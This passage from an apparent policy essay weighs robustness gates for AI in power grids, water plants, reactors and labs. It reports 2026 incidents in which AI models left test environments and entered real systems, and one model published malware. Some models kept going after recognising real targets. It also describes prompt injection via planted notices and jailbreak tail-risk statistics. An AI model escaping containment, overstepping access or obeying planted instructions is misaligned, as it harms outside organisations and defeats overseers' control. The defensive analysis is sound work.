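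The fallback has to work in the worst emergencies. Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure and AI depend on each other, since data centres need power, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore cut off the AI assistant just when the grid operator needs help restoring supply. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* adds that AI systems struggle with cascading failures that fall outside the assumptions used in their training. Keeping people ready for such emergencies is expensive because the utility has to pay for skills and equipment it seldom uses.

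**Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions** requires a different software design. David C credits researchers at Google and ETH Zurich with one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection this way, in 2025. In a simple version, an operator asks whether Thursday's pump maintenance clashes with a chlorine delivery. One model sees only this request and writes a plan to find the delivery date in the supplier's notice and compare it with the maintenance schedule. A second model reads the notice but may return only a date. Ordinary software checks that the answer is a date and carries out the plan. If the notice contains a hidden instruction to stop a pump, the software won't carry it out because the plan includes no such step.

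The design gives up some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive. If the notice also warns of a contaminated batch of chlorine, a plan that extracts only a date will miss the warning. An attacker can still supply a false date, and a malicious operator can still write a harmful request. The design also helps less when the model must summarise the notice for a person, because a summary can't be reduced to a date or a number.

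### The test environments that leaked in 2026

The best evidence against relying on containment comes from companies that specialise in AI and security. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model was the main driver and that OpenAI's training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved. OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

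The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations. The models' task was to break into fictional companies in a test environment belonging to Anthropic's partner Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, a model published malware that 15 outside systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

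Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would look excellent as a test result. But the earliest incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular discovered the open connection until late July. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

OpenAI separately reported that a misconfigured outside test environment had given its models access to the public internet. In another case, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. The testers had chosen to open that connection, so access limits could not have failed in the same way.

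Several protections failed together in the July cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the way the environment was configured. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The models' own judgement was not a reliable backup. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued anyway. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, but it had already broken in.

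Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models while it added protections. A new monitor looks for attempts to leave a test environment, blocks them, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It now asks external testers to check before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, to state in the prompt what the model must not touch, and to watch the model's actions live. Anthropic has also given METR, the independent evaluator, wide access to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI organised its response around containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response, and promised to review how external laboratories test its models.

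These tests were far from ordinary use. The companies were measuring hacking ability, so they gave models hacking tasks, and Anthropic's models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the behaviour. An assistant at a water plant would not be told to break into anything, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often it would leave its network unprompted.

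They are better evidence about the people who build the barriers. If an AI developer and a specialist testing company could overlook an open connection for about three months, a small utility could too. An inspector reviewing the plans for Irregular's environment would have approved a sealed design, because both companies believed it was sealed. A design gate therefore has to include tests of the installed system, repeated after changes to the network.

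Access limits work only if a compromised model cannot exceed its permissions, but in the OpenAI case the models found a way around the barrier. A hijacked model with strong hacking skills is more like a skilled intruder inside the network than a faulty controller. A dosing model that only turns sensor readings into valve settings has no such skills, so choosing a narrower model is a form of containment. A utility that replaces its assistant with a more capable one should test the barriers again, even if every permission stays the same.

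Supporters can reply that the developers could have used stronger barriers. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that it is standard practice to put high-security test environments behind a hardware data diode. He also questioned why the models could reach an intermediary server for downloading software, when people or other agents could have fetched the packages for them. A plant that only needs to send readings out can use a data diode fairly easily, but this doesn't help a plant whose model has to send commands back.

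### Operators who approve whatever the model proposes

Requiring operators to confirm a model's actions protects a plant only if they sometimes refuse. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff may come to rely on AI too much, overlook safety information that the AI missed, and lose the skills to run equipment without AI. In a simulated flight task in 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a usually reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to flag. Some also followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

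Workload makes this worse. Suppose a control room gets 1,000 alarms an hour and the assistant recommends an action for one in 20. The operator then has 50 recommendations an hour to judge, or 72 seconds for each with no other work. If nearly all of them are right, careful checking will seem like wasted effort for months before an attacker supplies a wrong one.

Operators can review each action more carefully if they have fewer to approve. If engineers are confident that 45 of those 50 actions are harmless under any conditions, an interlock can allow the assistant to take only those 45 without approval. The operator then has five decisions an hour, with 12 minutes for each. Safety then depends more on the engineers, who have to be right that the 45 actions are harmless even in combination.

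The agencies recommend training staff to check AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Operators also need practice at running the plant without the assistant. Both take up time the assistant was meant to save. Still, an approval screen that shows only the model's recommendation and explanation gives a busy operator little basis for rejecting the recommendation, so reviewers at a design gate should ask what independent evidence the operator sees.

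### Whether the limits remove the benefit

Some operators would lose very little under strict access limits. California's outage assistant, for example, saves analysts time without having permission to switch a line. Predictive maintenance can also run entirely on exported data. Most language model integrations now running in utilities are useful because they read and sort information faster than people can, and access limits preserve most of that benefit.

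Laboratories would lose much of the benefit of using agents if a scientist had to approve every movement or laser adjustment. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used the Model Hardware Standard to run one type of drug-response experiment about three times faster, with an agent coordinating instruments attached to three incompatible computers. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent developed a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 percent of the time without human help. Interlocks suit this work better than constant approval, though Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's limited understanding of physical space still calls for expert oversight. Genentech's researchers, for example, had to explain to Claude that foam in the samples was causing errors that it had treated as software bugs.

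Cyber defence is the most awkward case for limiting what a model can touch. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, recommends making resilience a central aim of US policy on AI security and helping operators use AI to defend operational technology. A defensive tool has to see much of the network to find an intruder, and may need permission to cut connections to stop one. An attacker who hijacked the tool would get the same access. A utility can let the tool watch through a one-way link and leave the response to people, but it would then respond more slowly to attackers who may be using AI themselves.

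Operators may remove limits to save money, even where the limits work well. Once an assistant has given good advice for a year, a manager can save on salaries by removing the approval step or the night shift that was the manual fallback. A design gate would have to treat such a change as a new connection, because it removes a protection the original approval depended on.

### Tests that access limits still require

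The agencies that recommend these limits also recommend regular red-teaming in addition to containment. The most useful test of the limits gives testers control of the model's output and has them try to do as much damage as they can with the access the plant has granted the model. The result doesn't depend on how hard the model is to hijack, and the test can expose dangerous combinations of permitted commands that the engineers overlooked. A grid operator should run it on a simulator or spare equipment, since a successful attack on the live grid could cause a blackout.

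The barriers need a separate test against the model's own abilities. Anthropic's rules for outside testers already include one. Before an evaluation, the model looks for weaknesses in its environment and then tries to get out, under close supervision and without internet access. A utility could ask its vendor to run the same test on a copy of the plant's setup, and to repeat it when a more capable model arrives.

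Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A utility could test its control room operators similarly by inserting bad recommendations during simulator sessions. If operators accepted 12 of 40, the utility would know that confirmation had failed 30 percent of the time under those conditions, and could decide whether it needed an interlock or a lighter workload for operators. People trying to deceive the operators should write the bad recommendations, because obvious mistakes would make confirmation look safer than it is.

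Evidence about the model matters most where these measures leave a serious route to harm. If a hijacked assistant can only delay a maintenance report, the utility has little reason to pay for months of test attacks on the model. It has a much stronger reason if operators must act on the assistant's advice within seconds. In a laboratory, a malicious user may want only the model's instructions for making something hazardous. Locking the robots would not stop that user from doing the work elsewhere, so the laboratory would still need to know how hard it is to get past the model's safeguards.

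## The case for adding no new requirement

Opponents of a new requirement argue that making utilities wait for permission is risky because defenders need AI before attackers make fuller use of it. They also argue that regulators already oversee grids and reactors, regardless of the software they run. They expect that passing a test would make operators overconfident, and that expensive tests would favor large vendors and leave small utilities with old equipment. Few people make all four arguments. Technology companies mostly make the argument about speed, officials at the nuclear regulator rely on existing rules, and some security researchers doubt that robustness is worth the trade-offs. Several of these opponents support other kinds of new rules.

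### Defending with AI before attackers do

The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Repairs are slower. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, with 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, but that share has held steady, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total.

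Attackers can also move faster once they are inside. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models in an isolated laboratory of industrial equipment, and they met every objective in eight scenarios (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. A utility analyst who reads the alerts each morning would respond hours too late.

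IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) describes an open letter from more than 100 technology, security and financial firms calling for infrastructure operators to have wider access to defensive AI. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. If that is right, a year spent on certification could take up much of that period.

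The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, applies the argument to operational technology. Its November 2026 paper makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration in three areas: stronger basic security, AI-enabled defence of industrial equipment, and resilience during disruption. The paper also asks for more money for poorer operators and for protection of old equipment that nobody can patch, according to The IT Nerd (2026) in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. It cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. Few operators could therefore run a plant by hand through a long attack, which makes early detection more valuable but also makes it riskier to depend on an AI system that an attacker could take over.

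Both the coalition and OpenAI support some regulation. The coalition's paper calls for stronger secure-by-design requirements. In October the coalition also urged CISA to issue a binding directive on operational technology that federal agencies own, as Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosts and users of AI to secure the systems they control.

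The need for speed in cyber defence is also a stronger reason to skip testing for some tools than for others. It is a good reason to let a utility use AI at once to search a copy of its software for flaws, because a hijacked tool could do little harm there. It is a weaker reason when the tool can act on the live network. It doesn't apply to an assistant that sets chlorine doses, because that assistant does nothing for cyber defence.

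### Utilities that went online first

Critics usually answer the argument from speed with the Carnegie paper's comparison to the 1990s, when utilities went online first and dealt with security later. FERC, the federal regulator of interstate electricity, approved the first eight mandatory cybersecurity standards for the grid only in January 2008. Most water systems still have no standards as strict. Attackers recently hit hundreds of these systems in at least 12 states, and Greig reports that much of the affected equipment had default passwords or none, shared a network with other systems, or should never have been online.

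John Strand, owner of the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the coalition's advice is great but that operators needed it "15 or 20 years ago". He said some old systems can't be replaced easily or even isolated without serious operational problems. Strand was criticising people who write standards without understanding old plants, but he also described the difficulty of adding security late. Sam Maesschalck of the training company Immersive Labs, quoted in *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, says the industry is "still struggling to unwind" the exposure created by connecting plants to business networks.

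Opponents of a gate can fairly answer that utilities got decades of use out of those connections, and that nobody has worked out whether the public would have been better off if they had waited. The failures were also mundane, and a 1995 rule requiring passwords and separate networks would have been cheap to follow and easy to check without anyone measuring resistance to attack. The comparison therefore supports early limits on what a model can reach more than it supports a pass mark. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, Robert M. Lee (2026), chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, similarly argues that operators should be able to see what is happening on their industrial networks before they add AI to them, though his company sells that kind of monitoring.

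### The power grid's existing rules

People who favor relying on existing law say that regulators should care about what happens to the grid, whichever technology caused it. McKinney and Python (2026) make the related point in *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that recent break-ins by AI may feel new, but good practice for preventing them has long existed.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which FERC approves and can enforce with fines. FERC describes the standards as "results-based" and lets each company decide how to comply. Energy Central notes that nearly all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. Four standards matter most for a company that wants to connect an AI assistant to a large control centre.

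| Standard | What the company has to show | What an attack on the model could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| CIP-002 | Which systems could affect the grid within 15 minutes, and how serious the effect would be | An assistant that only prepares tomorrow's outage plan probably doesn't count |
| CIP-004 | That it authorised access according to need | A planted document can misuse access that the company properly granted |
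| CIP-010 | That it authorised changes to recorded software, ports and patches, and checked that security controls still worked | The vendor can change a model that runs on the vendor's own computers |
| CIP-013 | That it had a plan for assessing vendors' security risks when buying | The plan need not include any test of the model's resistance |

An attacker could hide an instruction in a contractor's outage request that leads the assistant to recommend switching out the wrong line. The company could have complied with all four standards by categorising the assistant correctly, approving its access, recording its software and assessing its vendor, but none of them would have required it to test the assistant against such an attack first. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, also points out that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without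 changing the baseline that CIP-010 requires companies to record.

Opponents of new rules can reply that regulators are already adapting. FERC staff's report on their 2026 audits covers access for AI tools under CIP-004, according to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* adds that the auditors found AI tools with capabilities beyond what companies' own reviews had assessed. The auditors could find this without a new law. NERC is also exploring a parallel "100-series" of standards better suited to cloud services and outside vendors, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). Those standards would matter for language models, since most run on a vendor's computers.

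But adaptation is slow. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved 11 modified standards in March to accommodate virtual machines, which ordinary data centres had used for about 20 years. In its roadmap for the standards, NERC (2026) found that most of the operational technology behind generation and transmission now falls outside the stricter medium- and high-impact categories. Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice president quoted by the American Public Power Association, says the operating environment is "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development". The roadmap is meant to check the standards against AI and other risks (Buchanan, *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap*, 2026). For now, the grid's rules control who and what gets connected much better than how a connected model behaves under attack.

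### Nuclear plants

The argument from existing rules is stronger for reactors. Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), said in 2025 that a review had found the agency's regulations "fairly flexible enough to adapt" to AI (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). Nuclear Engineering International describes the review, which the Southwest Research Institute carried out. The NRC issued the final report in October 2024.

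A plant can change its equipment without the NRC's prior approval only if the change passes the tests in the regulation 10 CFR 50.59. Among other things, the change must not increase the likelihood of a safety-related malfunction more than minimally, or make possible a type of accident that the plant's safety analysis did not consider. Connecting a language model that could move control rods would almost certainly fail these tests, so the plant's operator would have to apply for a licence amendment and defend the design to the NRC's reviewers.

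A separate rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires "high assurance" that digital systems for safety, security and emergency response are protected against cyberattacks by attackers up to a strength that the NRC defines. Plants must evaluate changes to those systems before making them. The rule is close to a robustness gate because it specifies an attacker, applies before the connection and puts the burden of proof on the operator. In principle, it covers an attack on a model inside a protected system just as it covers an attack on a server.

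In practice, the existing requirements leave some gaps. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has a generative AI tool that searches its documents. Such a tool normally sits outside the protected systems, but a planted document could lead it to give an engineer the wrong step for a maintenance procedure. The plant would then depend on its reviewers to catch the error. If a model is inside the protected systems, compliance is hard to prove, because the usual evidence concerns network barriers, access controls and patches, and there is no accepted way to show high assurance for a language model.

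The NRC has been working on these questions, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) presented recommendations for developing guidance on AI. Fierce Network's opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* objects that the NRC still has no regulations written specifically for AI. This gap is less alarming than it sounds, because a rule about reactor safety can cover AI without mentioning it. Guidance on what counts as proof would help more than a separate AI rule. The details of the NRC's regulations may change, because a May 2025 executive order directed the agency to revise them wholesale.

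### Whether robustness is worth its price

The best research case against putting robustness first is *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. It argues that tackling robustness immediately is "likely counterproductive to most companies". Training a robust model can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computing as training a standard one, and the robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

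Their cost model compares those extra mistakes with the attacks that a robust model would stop. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that a robust version gives up. They assume that every attack on the ordinary version succeeds and that the robust version is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, the robust version is the better choice when *z* is less than *A* × *p*. For example, when the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate and 1 percent of inputs are attacks, the robust version must give up less than 0.95 percentage points, so its accuracy must be above 94.05 percent, even before counting the cost of training.

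The result changes if an attacker's success costs far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *k* times as much, their equation rearranges to:

*z* < *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

If one in 10,000 inputs to a water treatment plant's model is an attack and all mistakes are equally harmful, a robust model could give up less than 0.01 percentage points of accuracy before it did more harm than good. That limit rises to about 8.6 points if a successful attack is 1,000 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, and poisoned water could easily be that much worse than a slightly inefficient chemical dose.

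Raff and colleagues accept that costs can be this uneven. They recommend that three groups assess their models and make the riskiest ones robust: governments and their suppliers, high-value targets for attackers, and companies that supply models to others. Those exceptions would cover many of the integrations discussed here. So although their paper is good evidence against a robustness rule for every business that uses machine learning, it is rather weak evidence against one for a city's water plant.

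### What a pass would tell an operator

Critics also fear that operators would trust a certified model too much. Target, an American retailer, passed the payment card industry's security audit in September 2013, and within about three months thieves had stolen some 40 million customers' card numbers. A certificate could do harm at a water plant if a manager saw it as a reason to remove an approval step or widen an interlock's limits.

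A test can also focus on the wrong component. Raff and colleagues describe fraudsters who used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past facial recognition at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million. Their preferred remedy is to register people in person and give them cryptographic keys, rather than to make the face recogniser more robust. Testers who certified the recogniser would have missed this better solution.

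These are good reasons to certify the whole connection and to forbid operators from using a pass to justify dropping other protections, but weaker reasons to have no test. Target's case shows that an audited company can fail badly, but not that audited companies fail more often than others. An operator without a certificate may be just as overconfident, because it can rely only on the vendor's sales material.

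### Small vendors and small utilities

Testing costs roughly the same however many customers a vendor has. If an attack test cost a hypothetical $500,000, a vendor with 500 utilities as customers could recover it by charging each one $1,000, but a vendor with five would have to charge each one $100,000. A testing requirement would therefore favor large vendors, and if smaller ones left the market, more utilities would be exposed to the same attack.

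CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* found that differences in resources between operators strongly affect both their prospects of adopting AI and their ability to manage its risks. NERC acknowledges in a white paper on testing new technology that utilities face "substantial risks of regulatory penalties". A small utility might reasonably decide that a new system is a greater risk to its budget than an old one it knows how to defend to an auditor.

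Governments can keep the requirement and still reduce this burden by paying for shared tests of standard configurations and exempting assistants that only read harmless records. But a town that can't afford any test probably also can't afford the staff to supervise an AI system with access to its pumps. It may be right for such a town to keep its older controls rather than give an AI system that access, provided that someone helps it fix its passwords.

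### What delay costs

Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the tool helps, how much testing improves it, and how long testing takes. Suppose a defensive AI tool lowers a utility's yearly chance of a damaging attack by 2 percentage points, but attackers could hijack the tool, which adds 1 point. Testing would cut that added risk to half a point. Over the next three years, the utility avoids 3 points of risk if it connects the tool now. If it waits six months for testing, it gets two and a half years of use at 1.5 points a year, or 3.75 points. If it waits a full year, it avoids 3 points, the same as connecting now, so a longer wait would leave it worse off than using the untested tool.

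If the vendor replaces the model after one year instead of three, the break-even wait falls to four months. Rapid replacement therefore strengthens the argument against slow certification, even for people who think the test itself is useful.

All the figures in this example are invented, and the real ones are mostly missing. Some studies have measured how much time AI saves, such as California's outage reviews, and the Booz Allen tests show how fast an AI attacker can be in a laboratory. But there seems to be no published count of the attacks that AI defences have stopped at utilities, and no comparison between utilities that adopted such tools early and similar ones that waited. Nor has anyone established how long a serious attack test of a control room assistant would take. Official advice, as summarised by NSA, is to integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, which an operator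 can't judge well without such figures. A government that funds defensive AI for small utilities could collect some of these figures by connecting the utilities in random order and comparing the early groups with those still waiting.

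## Why a good average does not bound the worst case

A robustness gate needs a test result that predicts what attackers will achieve once the connection is live, but an attack success rate is only an average over the testers' attempts. Two formulas show the difference precisely.

Average robustness is an expected failure rate:

average failure rate = E[*p*(*x*)], for *x* from *D*

An input *x* is everything the model reads in one attempt, such as an outage request with a hidden instruction. *p*(*x*) is the probability that the model does something harmful after reading *x*. It is a probability because a language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once may succeed if repeated. *D* is the test distribution, the mixture of attacks that the testers use, and E is the expected value, the average of *p*(*x*) over that mixture.

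Worst-case robustness is a maximum:

worst-case failure rate = max *p*(*x*), for all *x* in *S*(*B*)

*B* is the attacker budget, and *S*(*B*) is the set of inputs that an attacker with that budget could find. The maximum is the value of *p*(*x*) for the most effective of those inputs. The formula does not include the testers' mixture *D*.

If a control room assistant ignores 999 of 1,000 planted notices but always obeys the other one, its average failure rate is 0.1 percent and its worst-case rate is 100 percent. A low average limits the danger from inputs that are common in the test. If one input makes up a tenth of all attempts, an average of 0.1 percent means it succeeds at most 1 percent of the time. But an input that makes up one attempt in a billion could succeed every time with the same average, and the average gives no information about inputs the testers would never have written.

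A model that rarely gives harmful answers in a simple test can still give them when a question is repeated many times or slightly reworded. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of them when it chose the most likely word at every step, but to 74 percent at least once when the researchers asked each question 10,000 times. The researchers also had another model reword the questions 25 ways, with no attempt to deceive. For one question to the model Phi-4, the most harmful rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. The exact figures are a poor guide to current commercial products, which have extra filters, but a test that asked each question once in one wording would have missed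 most of these failures.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts from *D* and none succeeds. If the true average failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this bound, fewer than one test campaign in 20 would have no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to language models, in a two-sided version that gives about 3.7/*n*.

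The table shows what clean tests leave open if an attacker then makes 100,000 attempts of the same kind.

| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they allow | Expected successes at that rate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 | Nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 | Nearly 100% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 0.3 | 26% |
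| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.01 | 1% |

The true rate may be far lower than the bound, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. The last row is based on the chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − *q*)^100,000, or roughly 100,000 × *q* when *q* is tiny. Keeping that chance below 1 percent requires *q* to be below about one in ten million, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 30 million tests.

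An automated attacker making one attempt a second would reach 100,000 attempts in 28 hours. Limiting attempts can therefore take much less work than running enough tests to cover that many. If a laboratory locks an account after 50 suspicious requests, keeping the chance of a successful attack from that account below 1 percent requires a success rate of no more than one in 5,000 requests. Running 15,000 tests without a successful attack would support that rate. The lockout helps less if the attacker has many accounts or plants instructions in documents that honest users open.

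Thirty million automated tests are feasible, since 1,000 copies of a model taking ten seconds per test would finish in about three and a half days. Deciding whether each answer was harmful is harder. If the program that judges the answers raises a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people have 3,000 false alarms to review. If it never recognises a certain kind of harm, more tests won't reveal it.

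The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers produce 10,000 attempts by rewording each of 200 ideas 50 times. If all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only 200 tests, and the upper bound is about 1.5 percent instead of 0.03 percent. The results from Angell and colleagues suggest that rewordings of the same idea do differ in whether they succeed, so the bound probably lies between these two figures.

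### Attackers who learn from each attempt

The 3/*n* bound applies to future attempts only if they come from the same mixture as the tests. An attacker who learns from a failed attempt changes the next one, so the attempts almost immediately stop coming from that mixture.

A lock with three wheels, each with 1,000 positions, has a billion combinations, so 30 million random tries have only a 3 percent chance of opening it. A tester who made those tries would probably never open the lock, and would report an upper bound of one in ten million on the chance that a random try succeeds. But if each wheel clicks at its correct position, a thief can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most 3,000 tries. A model's replies can give an attacker similar clues, because a partial answer shows that an attempt came closer to succeeding than one the model flatly refused.

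A serious test should let testers learn from their attempts, as attackers do. Their attempts then depend on one another, so *n* has to count whole campaigns rather than single attempts. If ten expert teams each spend a month attacking an assistant and all fail, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance that an equally skilled eleventh team succeeds is 26 percent. Getting that bound below 1 percent would take 299 failed campaigns. Nobody will pay for that many, and a real attacker might still be more skilled than all the testers.

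A more informative test reports risk at several levels of attacker effort. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) plot the attack success rate against the computing effort the attacker has spent. In their example, one model complies on the first attempt and another on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both a failure rate of 100 percent, although the second model takes ten times as much effort to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also warn that tests with fixed attacks can overstate robustness against attackers who adapt to a defence.

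Such a curve comes closer to the worst-case formula because it includes *B*. But it gives only a lower limit on the risk at each budget, since someone may know a more efficient attack than any the testers tried. It also measures only computing effort, while someone attacking a power grid may depend more on an engineer's knowledge or an insider's documents.

### What safety engineers concluded in 1993

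Aviation engineers faced the same problem without any attackers. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take more than 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years.

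Butler and Finelli examined two possible shortcuts. The first was to fix bugs as they appeared and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using experimental data, they estimated that for one program, finding only the last bug that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. The second was to have separate teams write several versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would not fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

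That experiment gives developers who rely on layers of filters reason for caution, because the filters may fail together, as two copies of one model can. Showing that the filters don't fail together would require almost as much testing as measuring the whole system directly.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion through a different kind of statistics. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after seeing it run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failing is:

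*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of completing another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it must first be observed running that long without failing. Other evidence helps less than engineers might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all eight earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning implies a 90 percent chance of success in the ninth. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its environment, and that description may not match the real program or environment.

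Littlewood and Strigini saw two ways to address this problem. Regulators can approve software on other grounds, as civil aviation does by requiring good practice without a measured failure rate. Or engineers can design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time followed the second approach. Designers could assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reduction in risk. An interlock that limits an AI assistant's commands applies the same principle.

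Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their basic message from 1993 still held, although faster computers had made very long tests practical. The doubt was now whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers could be trusted. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

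Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a universal numerical limit. The reliability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. Testing works well for demonstrating modest reliability, and 3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000 for inputs like those tested. A plant whose interlock stops every serious outcome may not need a more reliable model than that.

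### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from a failed attack if they measure how close it came to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query will produce a harmful output, even when the model never produces one during the test. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of queries to predict the highest probability in a much larger one.

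Their method converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. For the highest scores, the share of queries that score above ψ follows roughly this pattern:

log(share above ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

The researchers fit the constants *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the sample. To predict the worst of 100,000 queries, they extend the line to a share of one in 100,000.

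Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of test queries each have at least a one-in-a-million (10^-6) chance of producing a harmful output, and the riskiest 0.1 percent each have at least a one-in-a-thousand (10^-3) chance. Making queries ten times rarer has halved the exponent, from -6 to -3. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be -1.5 for the worst query in 10,000 and -0.75 for the worst in 100,000, or chances of about 3 percent and 18 percent. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore give clear warning of these risks even if it produced no harmful output.

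When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast risk for 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the worst query, their forecasting method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. The method offers no formal guarantee, and it can go wrong if the ten highest scores are unusual. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

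The method also requires future queries to come from the same distribution as the test queries, and Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt. A developer could use it to forecast what happens when 100,000 people try attacks of a known kind, but not what one team will find after studying a particular control room for six months.

Estimating all these tiny probabilities takes many samples. Angell and colleagues cut the number by a factor of 10 to 20 by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then correcting for the difference. Their method requires the model's weights, so the developer can use it, but a utility that rents the model through the cloud usually can't. They tested it on single questions to models that do not reason step by step, whereas an agent in a plant may take dozens of steps.

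### Proofs about one input and its neighbours

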